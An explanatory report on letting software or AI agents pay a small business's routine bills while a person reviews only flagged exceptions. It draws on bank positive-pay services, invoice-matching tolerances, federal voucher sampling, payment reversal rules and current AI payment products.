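# Reviewing only the exceptions when an AI system pays a business's routine bills

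## What reviewing only exceptions means

In exception review, software pays every bill that passes a set of checks, and a person decides only on the bills that fail one. Under the more familiar per-item approval, a person must approve every payment before the money moves. An AI system can now read a supplier's invoice, compare it with the order, choose the expense account and start the payment, so an owner could leave most routine bills to it and review only the exceptions.

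The idea is older than AI. In *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote that transaction volume and other pressures made it "virtually impossible" for the officials who authorize federal payments to review every invoice before approving payment. GAO reported that oversight had shifted from individual transactions to the systems that process them.

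Whether a business owner should switch to reviewing only the exceptions depends on how well the checks pick out wrong payments, and on whether the person reviewing the flags keeps reading them carefully when most are harmless. No published study appears to have followed owners as they reviewed AI-made payments over months, so the evidence has to come from similar settings, and some of it applies better than the rest.

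### One invoice, from arrival to settlement

Suppose a wholesaler emails a restaurant an invoice for ten drums of cooking oil. In the first step, called capture, software turns the invoice into data, such as the supplier's name, invoice number, amount, due date and bank details.

The next step is matching. In a three-way match, the software or a clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process* gives the strict version of the rule, in which an invoice enters the books and the payment schedule only when all three documents agree. If the restaurant ordered ten drums and received nine, an invoice for ten fails. Services usually come without a delivery receipt, so businesses tend to check them with a two-way match of order and invoice, as the payments company BILL explains. Many of an owner's most routine bills have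 even less to compare. A restaurant probably has no purchase order for its electricity, so the software can only check whether this month's bill resembles the previous ones.

Coding assigns the bill to an account in the books, here kitchen supplies. It makes little difference to who looks at the bill whether coding comes after matching, as in BILL's guide, or before it, as *Accounts Payable Process*, a guide from the payment company Corpay, has it. Approval is the decision that the business owes the money, and release is the instruction that sends it. GAO separates the two. An official in the unit that ordered the goods confirms that they came, and a different official, who can be personally liable for mistakes, authorizes the payment. In a small firm, a single click often does both. Reconciliation comes last, when someone compares the bank statement with the books.

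| Step | Per-item approval | Exception review |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Software reads the invoice | Software reads the invoice |
| Matching | Software compares the documents and shows the owner the result | Software compares the documents and flags a mismatch |
| Coding | Software suggests an account and the owner can correct it | Software assigns the account and may flag an unfamiliar one |
| Approval | The owner decides on every payment | The owner decides on flagged payments only |
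| Release | Money moves after the owner says yes | Money moves unseen if the payment passed, and after a yes if it did not |
| Reconciliation | The owner or a bookkeeper checks payments the owner has already seen | The owner or a bookkeeper may be seeing most payments for the first time |

PayStream Advisors' *The Accounts Payable Process* describes the usual setup, in which invoices that match within a set tolerance move on automatically and the rest become exceptions. The same trade guide estimates that exceptions often take up 30 to 50 percent of a clerk's time where the work is manual. That figure is rough, but it suggests that reviewing only the exceptions can still be a lot of work.

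### The terms, and two ways to miss

An exception, or flagged item, is a payment that the system holds for a person to review because it broke a rule or scored as risky. The escalation threshold is the amount, rule or risk score that determines which payments are held. A business can use one threshold or several together, such as an amount above $2,000, a change in a supplier's bank details, or a fraud model score above a set level.

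The default decision is whether the system pays, holds or returns a flagged payment if nobody answers by the deadline. In an example from Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation for developers who build AI agents, an expense waits up to seven days for a person's decision. If no answer comes, the sample code reports that it is escalating to a manager and stops with an error, so the expense stays unpaid. This is per-item approval because every expense waits. A developer could turn it into exception review by adding a test before the waiting step so that only some expenses reach it.

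A wrong payment is one that the owner would have stopped if they had known all the facts, such as a duplicate, an overcharge, or a payment to a supplier that does not exist. A miss is a wrong payment that goes through. A false alarm is a correct payment that the system flags, which takes some of the owner's attention and may lead to a late fee.

Prevalence is the share of wrong payments among the items the reviewer sees. The catch rate is the share of those wrong payments that the reviewer stops. Under per-item approval, prevalence equals the share of wrong payments in the whole business, which is usually tiny. Under exception review it should be higher, because the checks have already let most of the correct payments through.

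Per-item approval can miss in only one way: the owner looks at a wrong payment and approves it. Exception review can miss in two. The checks may never flag the payment, in which case no person had a chance to stop it. Or the checks flag it and the owner approves it anyway. (If the default decision is to pay, an unanswered flag has the same effect as an approval.)

Suppose the checks flag a share *f* of all wrong payments, and the owner catches a share *c* of the wrong payments that are flagged. Exception review then stops *f* × *c* of all wrong payments. Under per-item approval, the owner sees every payment and catches a share *c*₀ of the wrong ones. Exception review lets fewer wrong payments through only if *f* × *c* is larger than *c*₀. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, this requires the owner to catch a larger share of the wrong payments in the short queue than in the long one.

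That is plausible, because a person who approves a thousand bills in a row may not really be reading them. But it is an empirical claim about attention, so an owner cannot simply assume it. A lower threshold flags more of the wrong payments, which raises *f*, but it also lengthens the queue and adds false alarms, which may lower *c*. An owner might still choose exception review to save time, even if it misses slightly more wrong payments, but should understand that tradeoff.

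### Spending limits and checks after payment

People sometimes use "exception review" for arrangements that work quite differently, such as a hard spending limit. An owner gives an AI agent a card that declines any payment above $500, and nobody reviews the payments. The limit caps the damage from any single payment, but the card still allows a wrong payment of $490 and declines a correct one of $510. Unless there is also a monthly cap, it allows ten wrong payments of $490 too. An escalation threshold of $500 would instead send the $510 bill to a person who can approve it.

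The other is checking after payment. GAO describes a federal procedure called fast pay, under which agencies paid invoices of up to $25,000 first and verified afterwards that the goods had arrived. Agencies could use it only when distance and poor communications made earlier verification impractical, and only with suppliers that had a good continuing relationship with the agency and agreed to repair, replace or correct anything unsatisfactory. GAO also suggested excluding first-time suppliers until the agency was satisfied with them.

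Those conditions served the same purpose as the reviewer in exception review. No one checked an invoice before it was paid, so the agency relied on the supplier to correct any errors. Some agencies wanted to go further and check only a sample of the paid invoices. At one of them, the inspector general found that over five months 10 percent of invoices paid under fast pay had incorrect or missing supporting documents, which GAO attributed to poor controls over review and processing. The share of money lost may have been much less, but the figure shows how many paperwork errors can build up when invoices are checked after payment.

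A business can combine a hard cap, a lower threshold, and a later check of a sample of the unflagged payments. GAO expected sampling to continue even under full automation, as a periodic test of whether the system works. Sampling is also one of the few ways an owner can learn about wrong payments that were never flagged. Whether the owner can then recover the money depends on how the payment was made.

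### Card, bank debit and wire

A card charge is the easiest of the three to undo. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank returns a disputed charge to the merchant's bank. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) groups the grounds for a chargeback into fraud, authorization faults, errors at the point of payment and disputes over the goods or services. The merchant's bank can contest the claim with documents, and Mastercard rules on it if the banks cannot settle. The August 2023 edition of Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* generally allows 90 days to charge back a duplicate charge or an incorrect amount, and in most cases 120 days for goods that never arrived. A business that disputes an amount needs a document showing the correct one, because a verbal price agreement does not count. It recovers only the difference between the two amounts.

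Business cardholders depend on these network rules more than consumers do. The federal consumer credit law covers business cards only in limited situations, including liability for unauthorized use, according to *Does the Truth in Lending Act apply to credit cards* from the OCC, the US bank regulator. For a billing error such as a wrong amount, BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019) refers banks to the card issuer's rules.

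With a bank debit, the supplier pulls the money from the business's account. In the United States, most such debits run over the ACH network, whose rules are set by an organization called Nacha. The window for returning an unauthorized debit is far shorter. According to Longo's *Disputed ACH Entries*, a bank must return an unauthorized corporate debit by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. A consumer has 60 calendar days. After the business deadline, a return needs the permission of the bank that originated the debit. Nacha's *EUB Limitation of Warranty Claims* (2021) allows a year for warranty claims over payments to business accounts, but these claims can be contested, unlike a timely return.

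The window may get even shorter for some returns. Nacha's *Request for Comment/Request for Information* (2026) proposes making the deadline nine and a half hours earlier, starting in September 2028, for certain return reasons that a computer can decide alone, such as duplicate entries and stop payments. The change would not apply to unauthorized business debits.

A wire is hard to reverse. The Federal Reserve describes settlement on Fedwire, its large-value transfer service, as "immediate, final and irrevocable." New York's version of the commercial code, set out in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), lets a sender cancel if the bank has a reasonable chance to act before it accepts the order. After that, the sender can cancel only if the bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, the order must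 also have been unauthorized, or the sender must have mistakenly issued a duplicate, paid the wrong party or sent too much. The sender normally owes the bank its costs, including reasonable attorney's fees, even if the attempt fails. LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) calls the rules "quite bank-friendly" in discussing a law firm that a hacker tricked into wiring $580,000.

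Some of these remedies, especially a business's right to return a debit, depend on whether the payment was unauthorized. If an owner gave an AI agent authority to pay bills and the agent then agreed to a bad debit, the owner may have trouble claiming that nobody authorized it.

An owner who reads the statements once a month will usually find a duplicate card charge in time to dispute it, but will find most bad debits after the return deadline. So the system might reasonably pay an $800 bill by card without review, but hold the same bill for a person to check if it is to be paid by wire. Some banks also offer positive pay, which lets a business screen checks and debits before they clear.

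### The owner as reviewer

Most guidance on payment controls assumes an organization has several people. GAO lists separation of duties among its basic examples of internal control, and Cloudflare's sample code for sensitive operations rejects a second approval from the same user. But a business owner often orders the goods, accepts the delivery, and approves the bill. There may be no second approver, and no manager to take over when a system escalates a bill after 24 hours.

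A clerk is employed to review payments, but an owner gets the flag while serving customers or driving to a site. What the system does when nobody answers therefore matters more than it would in a staffed office. If it holds the payments, a busy week leads to late fees and annoyed suppliers. If it pays them, flagged payments go out without review whenever the owner is too busy to respond.

The owner bears the loss, and so has a strong reason to care, and an owner who unpacked the delivery may spot a false invoice faster than any clerk could. How far these advantages offset the distractions is unknown. Much of the research on reviewing has studied employees and experimental volunteers, who have neither the owner's knowledge of the business nor the owner's stake in it.

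The running example is an invented firm that makes 1,000 payments a month, five of them wrong. Its one owner reviews whatever the system flags. Five is a round number, not an estimate of how often real businesses or AI systems pay the wrong bill.

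## Exception review in banking and accounts payable before AI agents

Businesses reviewed only the exceptions well before AI systems could pay bills. By 2002, a large US bank was recommending a form of this practice to a customer for paper checks. Accounting programs apply it to invoices, and since the 1960s federal agencies have been able to examine only a sample of their smaller bills.

Most of the public information about these systems consists of their written rules, which appear in bank guides, software manuals, statutes and a court ruling. These documents are good evidence of how the review works, including what raises a flag and what happens if nobody responds by the deadline, but poor evidence of whether anyone looks closely at the flagged items.

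### Positive pay and reverse positive pay

Positive pay is a bank service that compares every check presented for payment with a list of the checks the business has written. In the 2010 ruling *Cincinnati Insurance Company v. Wachovia Bank, National Association*, a federal judge in Minnesota explained that without the list, a bank cannot know whether its customer wrote a particular check, for how much, or to whom. In the judge's example, a business tells its bank that check 7394 is for $15,286.25 and goes to Acme, Inc. If someone presents a check with that number made out to Jane Smith, the bank's computer finds the mismatch, and the bank can ask the business before paying.

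Christian Financial Credit Union's *Positive Pay Exceptions*, a guide for business customers, describes the daily routine. The business enters the checks it has issued. At about 8:00 a.m. the credit union uploads the checks that have come in, and the software lists those that do not match. The owner opens an image of the check, compares it with the issue record, and decides by noon whether to pay or return it. Returning a check takes slightly more work than paying it, because it also requires selecting a reason and writing a note.

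Under reverse positive pay, the bank shows the business every check presented, and the business compares them with its own list instead of sending that list to the bank. MidSouth Bank's *Positive Pay & Reverse Positive Pay* recommends the reverse service for businesses that write very few checks and ordinary positive pay for those with moderate to high volumes. MidSouth's reverse service does not screen checks presented at a branch.

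Reverse positive pay is therefore close to per-item approval. The customer has to review every check, which can be far more work than reviewing only the exceptions under positive pay. Chris Ritchie, a senior vice president at Huntington Bank, told Kroll, a firm that administers class-action settlements, that about 1 percent of checks become exceptions under positive pay. This is one banker's estimate for an unusual kind of customer. If it held for the example firm, and the firm paid all its bills by check, the owner would review 10 checks a month instead of 1,000.

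The demonstration screen in U.S. Bank's *Positive Pay Exception List* has nine exception codes. Several mean that the check doesn't match the business's list of issued checks, either because the business never reported issuing it or because the amount, payee or check number is wrong. Others cover a check that the business has canceled or stopped, a check that seems to have been processed already, and a payee name that nobody has reviewed. One code flags checks above a dollar amount, which is a simple escalation threshold.

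Many flags come from mistakes in the list of issued checks rather than from fraud. Christian Financial cites missing or incorrect issue data as a common cause. An owner who forgets to enter Friday's checks will get a false alarm as each one reaches the bank, and may start to assume that any flag is just the result of a clerical error.

The larger limitation is that positive pay tests only whether a check is one the business wrote, not whether the business owed the money. If the firm writes a check to a supplier that does not exist, or pays one invoice with two separate checks, those checks will match the list. The check would also match if an AI agent paid the wrong bill and then uploaded the list. All five of the example firm's wrong payments could be of this kind, in which case the share that the system flags, *f*, would be close to zero.

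Positive pay can also miss tampering if the bank does not compare the detail that was changed. BankersOnline reports a dispute over an altered check that passed through a Wachovia system, which did not detect changes to payee names. A Federal Reserve Bank argued that Wachovia should also have reviewed high-value checks manually. An owner who signs up should ask whether the bank compares payee names as well as check numbers and amounts.

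Electronic debits work differently because the business has no list of them to send. Christian Financial treats every debit as an exception until the business writes a rule that covers it, such as always paying a certain company. So the owner starts with something like per-item approval and moves to exception review one rule at a time. Each rule leaves fewer debits to review, but a rule that names only the company would presumably let that company's overcharges through too.

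### The cutoff and the default decision

A reviewer typically has a few hours to decide on an exception. *How to Handle Positive Pay Exceptions*, a guide from the vendor Positive Pay Maker, attributes this to the bank's own deadline, which is generally midnight of the banking day after the check is presented. MidSouth asks for an answer by 11:00 a.m.

Banks differ on what they do with a check when the customer doesn't respond. For reverse positive pay, NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures* and Huntington's *Reverse Positive Pay user guide* set the default to pay. Alpine Bank's *Reverse Check Positive Pay*, a guide to a service the bank lists as coming soon, sets the opposite default. For ordinary positive pay, Heartland Bank's *Decisioning Positive Pay Exceptions* sets the default to return. Community Bank, N.A.'s *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay* gives the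 same default for checks and debits, but the bank accepts undecided electronic credits.

| Bank | Service | Time to decide | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBH Bank | Reverse positive pay | 8:30 a.m. to noon, Central | The bank pays the check |
| Huntington | Reverse positive pay | 8:30 a.m. to 3:00 p.m., Eastern | The bank pays the check |
| Alpine Bank | Reverse positive pay | 6:00 a.m. to noon, Mountain | The bank returns the check |
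| Heartland Bank | Positive pay | About 5:00 a.m. to noon, Central | The bank returns the check |
| Community Bank, N.A. | Positive pay | Until a daily cutoff | The bank returns checks and debits |

These five banks show that an owner cannot guess a service's default from its name, though they are not a representative survey.

To compare the defaults, suppose the example firm pays everything by check, so about 50 checks reach its bank each business day. One morning the owner is out on a job and misses the cutoff. Under NBH's rule, the bank pays all 50. If five wrong payments a month arrive at random, the day's batch has a little under one chance in four of including one that the owner might have stopped. Under Alpine's rule, the bank returns all 50, though almost all are good. Dozens of suppliers go unpaid, and some may charge a fee or ask for cash next time.

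At Ritchie's 1 percent rate, ordinary positive pay would flag about one of the same firm's checks every two days. If the firm missed a morning's review and the default was return, the bank would bounce at most one good check on a typical day. Returning undecided items is therefore much less disruptive when the queue is short than when it contains every check, which may be why Huntington uses different defaults for its two services. Ritchie still called the pay default on the reverse service "risky" and said customers cannot change it.

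A single forged check can cost far more than many late fees, so counting checks is not enough to decide whether to pay or return them by default. Some banks let the customer decide. A contract from the bank Extraco in Law Insider's *Common use of Reverse Positive Pay Services Clause in Contracts* has the business choose its default response in advance. In U.S. Bank's *Positive Pay* demonstration, two sample items are set to pay by default and one to return.

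Banks try to keep customers from forgetting the review. Huntington recommends an alert that repeats before the cutoff if the customer has not reviewed the checks, and Christian Financial's example sends text messages at 8, 9 and 10 a.m. Reminders help much less when a customer opens the list but does not read it. NBH lets the user select several checks and apply one decision to all of them, and Christian Financial has a similar view. An owner in a hurry can approve the morning's whole list in a few clicks, and the bank's record could look the same as if the owner had studied every image.

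### Who bears the loss

Section 4-401 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that U.S. states enact with small variations, lets a bank charge a customer's account only for items the customer authorized. A bank that pays a forged or altered check therefore ordinarily bears the loss, even if it was not careless. Section 4-103 lets the bank and the customer change these rules by agreement, but the bank cannot disclaim responsibility for bad faith or for failing to use ordinary care.

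The outcome of the Wachovia case depended on such an agreement. In late 2005, Schultz Foods wrote a check for $153,856.46 to Amerada Hess. Thieves stole it and changed the payee to Kenneth Payton, an unwitting accomplice, who deposited the check and wired the money to Singapore. Schultz Foods had already experienced check fraud three times, and Wachovia had absorbed any losses. After the first and third incidents, the bank told the company it should either close a compromised account or adopt positive pay. The company closed accounts and never adopted positive pay.

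This time Wachovia refused to repay. The company's insurer, Cincinnati Insurance, covered the loss and sued the bank. Wachovia relied on its deposit agreement, which barred a customer who failed to use an anti-fraud service from claiming for a loss the service was designed to prevent.

The insurer argued that Schultz Foods had taken other precautions, such as reviewing its monthly statements. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota read the agreement as requiring both the precautions and the service. The insurer also objected that the release was broad enough to protect even a careless bank. The court agreed that it was too broad, but the insurer had not alleged that Wachovia was careless, and the court left the rest of the release in force.

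The cost argument is the most relevant to a small business. Schultz Foods had assumed that positive pay would cost tens of thousands of dollars to set up. The insurer conceded that the real figure was under $500 and did not dispute that credits from the bank would have more than covered the running fees. The court held that the company's mistaken belief did not make the requirement unreasonable. Wachovia's earlier generosity did not help the company either, because the agreement let the bank waive its rights once without losing them later. The company, and therefore its insurer, bore the whole loss.

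This is one trial court's decision under Pennsylvania law, and it depended on the wording of one contract. The Oklahoma Bankers Association (2010) recommended the case to its members, though it told them that the decision was not officially published and would not bind Oklahoma courts. Nebraska Banker (2011) reported that some larger banks had added similar language to their standard agreements. It also reported that customers resisted positive pay because the bank normally had to cover a forged check, so they saw the service as an expense with no benefit. Customers whose agreements include the new language can no longer assume that the bank will cover a forged check.

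The ruling concerns a business that declined the service, so it does not settle what happens when a business signs up and then misses an exception. If the default is to return the check, there is usually no fraud loss. If the default is to pay, the bank would probably argue that the customer could have stopped the check and had agreed that silence meant approval. Huntington tells customers that they are responsible for reviewing checks each business day and that failing to do so could cause a financial loss.

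Owners also have a duty to read their bank statements, whether or not they use positive pay. The West Virginia Legislature's *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration*, that state's version of section 4-406, requires customers to examine statements with reasonable promptness and report any forgery or alteration they should have noticed. A customer who doesn't do so within a reasonable period, at most 30 days, can lose the right to claim for later forgeries by the same wrongdoer. If the bank was careless too, the two share the loss. After one year, the customer loses the claim regardless of who was careful. A deposit agreement can shorten that year to as little as 30 days (LexisNexis, 2018).

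These rules cover checks; cards, electronic debits and wires have different deadlines. The statute places the duty on the customer, so an owner who uses software to pay bills still needs someone to read the statement.

### Matching with a price tolerance

Three-way matching can catch some of the wrong payments that positive pay lets through, because it checks whether the business owes the invoiced amount. Prices change and deliveries come up short, so accounting programs let a business set a tolerance, the difference it will accept without review.

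Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview* gives the example of an order for 50 desks at $100 each. Only 48 arrive, but the receipt goes through because the shortfall is 4 percent and the business allows a 10 percent difference in quantity at this stage. The supplier then bills for 48 desks at $115 each. That is 15 percent above the order price, and the business allows a difference of only 10 percent, so the program holds the invoice as an exception. The purchasing manager can correct the price or override the flag.

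The extra charge is 48 × $15, or $720. If the supplier had billed $110 each, the price would have been within the tolerance, and the business would have paid an extra $480 without anyone seeing it. A supplier who learned the tolerance could overcharge by just under that amount on every order.

In Sage's example, the user investigates, learns that the supplier had misquoted the price, and decides to keep the desks. But selecting the override is enough to post the invoice, so a manager could have posted it without calling the supplier.

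Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* gives two examples of a fictional company that sets different tolerances for different goods. Comparing them with the desk example shows a weakness of percentage tolerances.

| Item | Ordered price | Billed price | Difference | Tolerance | Extra cost | Price test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines | 8,000 | 8,100 | 1.25% | 8% | 500 | Passes |
| 48 desks | 100 | 115 | 15% | 10% | 720 | Flagged |
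| 200 USB drives | 10.00 | 10.05 | 0.5% | 2% | 10 | Passes |
| 2 computer mice | 40 | 41 | 2.5% | 2% | 2 | Flagged |

The company's staff have to deal with an overcharge of 2 on the mice, while an extra 500 on the machines goes through. Microsoft's software can also apply a tolerance as a fixed amount to the line total, which would help. The shipping charge on the invoice for the machines also rose from 3,000 to 4,000, but the invoice passes because the example compares only the line for the machines.

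Some flags reflect the business's own record-keeping more than anything the supplier did. In Microsoft's second example, two computers have arrived, but the worker in the receiving department was interrupted before recording them, so the program finds no receipt and the invoice fails. Sage warns that orders arriving in several shipments can also cause exceptions. An owner who accepts deliveries during the week but does the paperwork on Sunday would probably see many of these flags.

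In invoice matching, too, a company's settings determine what happens to a discrepancy that nobody reviews. The company in Microsoft's example can require approval for discrepancies, in which case someone must tick a box before the invoice can enter the books. Otherwise, the invoice can go ahead with only a warning icon. In Sage, transaction types that use match tolerances skip the approval workflow, so turning on matching replaces per-item approval for those transactions. A business might not expect this from a feature that Sage presents as a control. Sage Intacct's *2026 R2 intelligent 3 way matching automation* (2026) describes AI that does the comparison and lists the discrepancies, but a person still edits or posts the exceptions.

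### Sampling smaller federal bills

Staff at US government agencies normally examine each voucher, the document that supports a payment, before payment. Under 31 U.S.C. 3521, the head of an agency can have them examine a statistical sample instead if that would save money. The head of the Government Accountability Office can cap the dollar amount of vouchers that can be sampled.

The cap was $300 in GAO's instructions of February 1975 and had reached $2,500 by 2000. It was still $2,500 in the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation Volume 5, Chapter 5* (2022), which the department reissued in October 2024. Agencies set their own limits below the cap by comparing costs. Sampling is worthwhile if the cost of examining the sample plus the expected losses on unexamined vouchers is less than the cost of examining every voucher.

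In sampling, staff review vouchers chosen at random, not those flagged as exceptions, so most wrong payments in the sampled group will go through unseen. But the agency can use the sample to estimate how many errors the whole group contains, which it cannot do from a queue of flagged items. GAO acknowledged that sampling raises the risk of undetected overpayments and asked agencies to examine more where the risk was higher.

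The rule also limits the personal liability of the officials who authorize payments. Under the statute, an official who relies on the sampling procedure in good faith is not liable for a voucher that went unexamined because of it, as long as the agency diligently tries to recover the money. The government then bears the loss. A business owner can adopt the same procedure but would still bear the loss, because the money is the owner's.

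GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) is more informative than the bank guides because it includes a count of what reviewers did. The Defense Department's payment service handled about 78,000 contract vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. Software passed and paid about 35,000 of them automatically. The other 43,000, more than half, were exceptions that went to some 120 examiners and supervisors for reasons such as a modified contract, special payment instructions or a failed test.

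A separate team, equivalent to six and a half full-time employees, reviewed vouchers before payment. Federal rules required examining every voucher above $2,500, which came to 55,000 a month. The team examined about 1,500, or less than 3 percent. In a ten-month review of vouchers that examiners had prepared by hand, it found errors in 13.4 percent, including about $4.8 million in overpayments. GAO did not accept that rate as an estimate for the other vouchers because it was unclear how the samples and their sizes had been chosen, and because the analysis counted only the first error on each invoice.

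The payment service asked to raise the cap to $500,000. Its team would then have read every hand-prepared voucher at or above that amount and a sample of everything else, covering 53 percent of the dollars instead of 6.5 percent. GAO refused, finding the projected savings of $4.2 million a year unjustified. It also objected that the service seemed to be basing the threshold on the number of available staff rather than on the risk and error rate it could accept. GAO also declined to treat automated payments more leniently than manual ones. Under the 2022 defense regulation, which is more relaxed on that point, a fully automated system that can test every record before payment removes the need for manual examination.

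## What AI payment and expense agents send to a person

Positive pay and invoice matching help decide which payments to hold. Companies now also sell AI agents that prepare or make payments. As of December 2026, some of these agents ask a person about every payment, others ask about none and rely on a spending limit, and a few ask only about the exceptions. The best documented of these few, from the business card and expense software company Ramp, reviews employees' expenses rather than suppliers' bills.

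Like the bank guides, these companies' product materials are better evidence of which payments the software holds than of how many wrong payments it lets through.

### Asking about every payment

Aion, a business banking platform, launched Aion Agent on November 2, 2026. The agent prepares bill payments, logs in to suppliers' websites and keeps the accounting records up to date. According to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), a guide for small businesses, every payment waits until someone with approval rights signs in to Aion and approves it. Users can also direct the agent from Slack, ChatGPT or Claude, but typing "yes" there does not approve a payment.

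The one exception is a standing order, which lets the agent pay a named supplier on a set schedule, up to a set amount, without asking each time. This amounts to exception review for a single recurring bill. If a restaurant whose electricity usually costs $600 a month sets a limit of $900, the agent sends a $1,400 bill to the owner but pays a mistaken $850 bill without asking. A limit below $850 would catch that mistake but would also hold more correct bills in a hot summer.

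AI AdValorem favors this design because the owner hands over the tedious preparation and keeps the decision. It suggests spending five minutes each morning on the queue, which may be enough for a firm with a few bills a day. The example firm makes about 50 payments each business day, so its owner would have about six seconds for each and would approve most of them without reading them. AI AdValorem also notes that no independent source has published error rates for the agent.

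The payments company Stripe applies the same rule to online purchases. Its Link wallet for agents, launched in April 2026, is mainly for consumers who use personal AI agents. In Stripe's launch announcement, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill explains that the agent sends a request describing the purchase, which the person reviews on the web or in a phone app. Link gives the agent a way to pay, such as a single-use card number, only after the person approves.

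Stripe promotes the wallet partly on security, because the agent never sees the person's own card or bank details. At launch, Stripe said it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents can act without further approval, so anyone who adopts the wallet for its approval step should check occasionally that the step is still switched on.

In both products, the agent prepares at least some of what the person sees. If an agent copies new bank details from a fraudulent email, the approval screen might show a familiar supplier's name next to a thief's account. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, warns that giving one AI access to a company's email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can merge controls that used to be separate. Human approval restores some of that separation, but mainly when the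 person checks something the agent did not write, such as the original invoice.

The design of the screen also affects how much a person reviews. Atlar's *Agentic workflows, new agent architecture, skills, and more*, release notes for its financial software, describes a table of the agent's suggestions. The user can open each one to edit the amount or recipient, or approve them in bulk. As with NBH Bank's list of checks, one decision can cover many items that nobody has opened.

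### Paying invoices that someone has already approved

In October 2026, Visa and two payments companies, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which an AI agent pays invoices. The pilot covers only invoices that buyers have approved, according to the companies' announcement, which appears in La Provincia Unica TV's *Visa, BILL e Billtrust lanciano il primo progetto pilota live* (2026). Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the payments themselves as needing no human authentication.

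The pilot therefore automates the release of payment and leaves approval with the buyer. After a business approves an invoice in its accounting software, an employee may still have to log in to the supplier's website to pay it. BILL's agent does this instead, using a digital token in place of the business's payment details. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), Billtrust verifies the agent before admitting it to a supplier's portal. Mark Nelsen, a Visa executive, argued that businesses should not have to choose "between automation and control."

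How much a person sees depends on how the buyer approves invoices. An owner who reads every invoice still uses per-item approval. If the owner's software approves any invoice that matches its order, the owner uses exception review, and the agent could pay invoices that no person has read.

The agent can also make mistakes after the approval. It might select the wrong invoice in a portal, or pay an invoice twice after a page fails to load. Unless another check compares each payment with the approved invoice, the owner would probably find such an error only at reconciliation.

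Many businesses seem wary of letting AI make payments at all. PYMNTS and Velera surveyed 2,474 small and mid-size businesses and found that 21 percent wanted AI from their financial institution to pay bills or invoices, while 31 percent wanted it to track expenses and bills.

### Cards with a limit and no reviewer

Mercury, a financial platform for entrepreneurs, introduced agent cards in August 2026. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, the business builds and runs its own AI agent, and Mercury provides the card and the controls. A person creates the card and sets its limits, and the agent can then buy from online merchants that accept Mastercard.

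Nobody approves each purchase. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, the agent's card declines any transaction outside the company's rules on budget, merchant or spending category. Mason writes in *Vault API*, Mercury's notes for developers, that the agent also cannot create another agent card, raise a card's limit or unfreeze a card.

This is a hard spending limit, so there is no queue of exceptions for a person to review. PYMNTS points out that an employee can ask for an exception, but the agent's card declines the charge.

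Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, told Fast Company that customers had already been giving agents ordinary virtual cards. Mercury's new agent cards add better controls and a way to audit what the agent spent. Mercury's press release, in 01net's *Mercury Launches Spend with Agent Cards and Intelligent Budgets*, says that founders can create budgets within minutes and without a finance team. Agent cards look safer than ordinary cards, but whether they are safer than having a person read each payment depends on how low the limits are and how carefully the person reads.

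The sample code in Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, documentation for a service that creates similar cards, allows $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month. An agent that began making bad purchases on the first of the month could therefore make ten at $100 each before the card declined the next one.

Stripe also lets a business's own software approve or decline each purchase as it happens. The software has two seconds by default to answer before Stripe applies the card's standing rules. No person can review a purchase that quickly, so Stripe suggests declining anything that looks wrong and flagging it to the agent or a human reviewer. Supplier bills are easier to hold for review because they usually arrive days or weeks before they are due.

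### Asking only about the exceptions

Payouts.com, another payments company, comes closer to having people review only the exceptions among supplier payments. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company's Digital Employee agents, launched in July 2026, match invoices with purchase orders, make payouts, and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits.

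The company promises on its product page, *Digital Employee*, to turn every ambiguous decision into a "20-second review." Twenty seconds is enough to compare two amounts on a screen, but not to phone a supplier about a change of bank details. The company also lets customers cap spending by agent, day and vendor, and write rules in plain English. Its example rule requires two people to approve wires above $50,000, which a business with one owner could not do.

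Ramp has published more than the others about how its software selects what to show a person. Its Policy Agent checks each of a company's expenses against its expense policy.

| Product | What a person decides | What goes through without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Aion Agent | Every payment outside a standing order | Standing orders within their limit |
| Stripe's Link wallet for agents, at launch | Every purchase | Nothing |
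| BILL, Visa and Billtrust pilot | Whether to approve the invoice, under the buyer's own rules | The payment of an approved invoice |
| Mercury agent cards | The limits, in advance | Every purchase within the limits |
| Payouts.com Digital Employee | Decisions outside preset limits | Payouts within the limits |
| Ramp Policy Agent | Expenses that are unclear or fail the business's conditions for automatic approval | Clearly compliant expenses that meet those conditions |

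### How Ramp's Policy Agent sorts expenses

Ramp's customer help page *Use Policy Agent for approvals* describes three recommendations the agent can make. The agent recommends approval when an expense clearly complies with the policy, rejection when it clearly breaks the policy, and review by a person in all other cases, such as when a receipt is missing or the policy is ambiguous. It bases its recommendation on information such as the receipt, the merchant, the employee's department and the card used.

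Suppose an employee submits a flight with a seat upgrade, which the policy does not mention. In Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews*, the agent sends this expense to a person and points out the gap. The controller, who runs the company's accounting, then adds a rule allowing upgrades under $200 for certain roles only. After that, the agent can decide similar cases alone. As with Christian Financial's debit rules, this shortens the queue but risks a badly written rule.

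A recommendation to approve leads to automatic approval only when it meets conditions the business sets, such as an amount under $1,000, a particular department or a low-risk merchant. If the amount must be under $1,000, a $1,800 laptop would still go to a person even if it complied fully with the policy.

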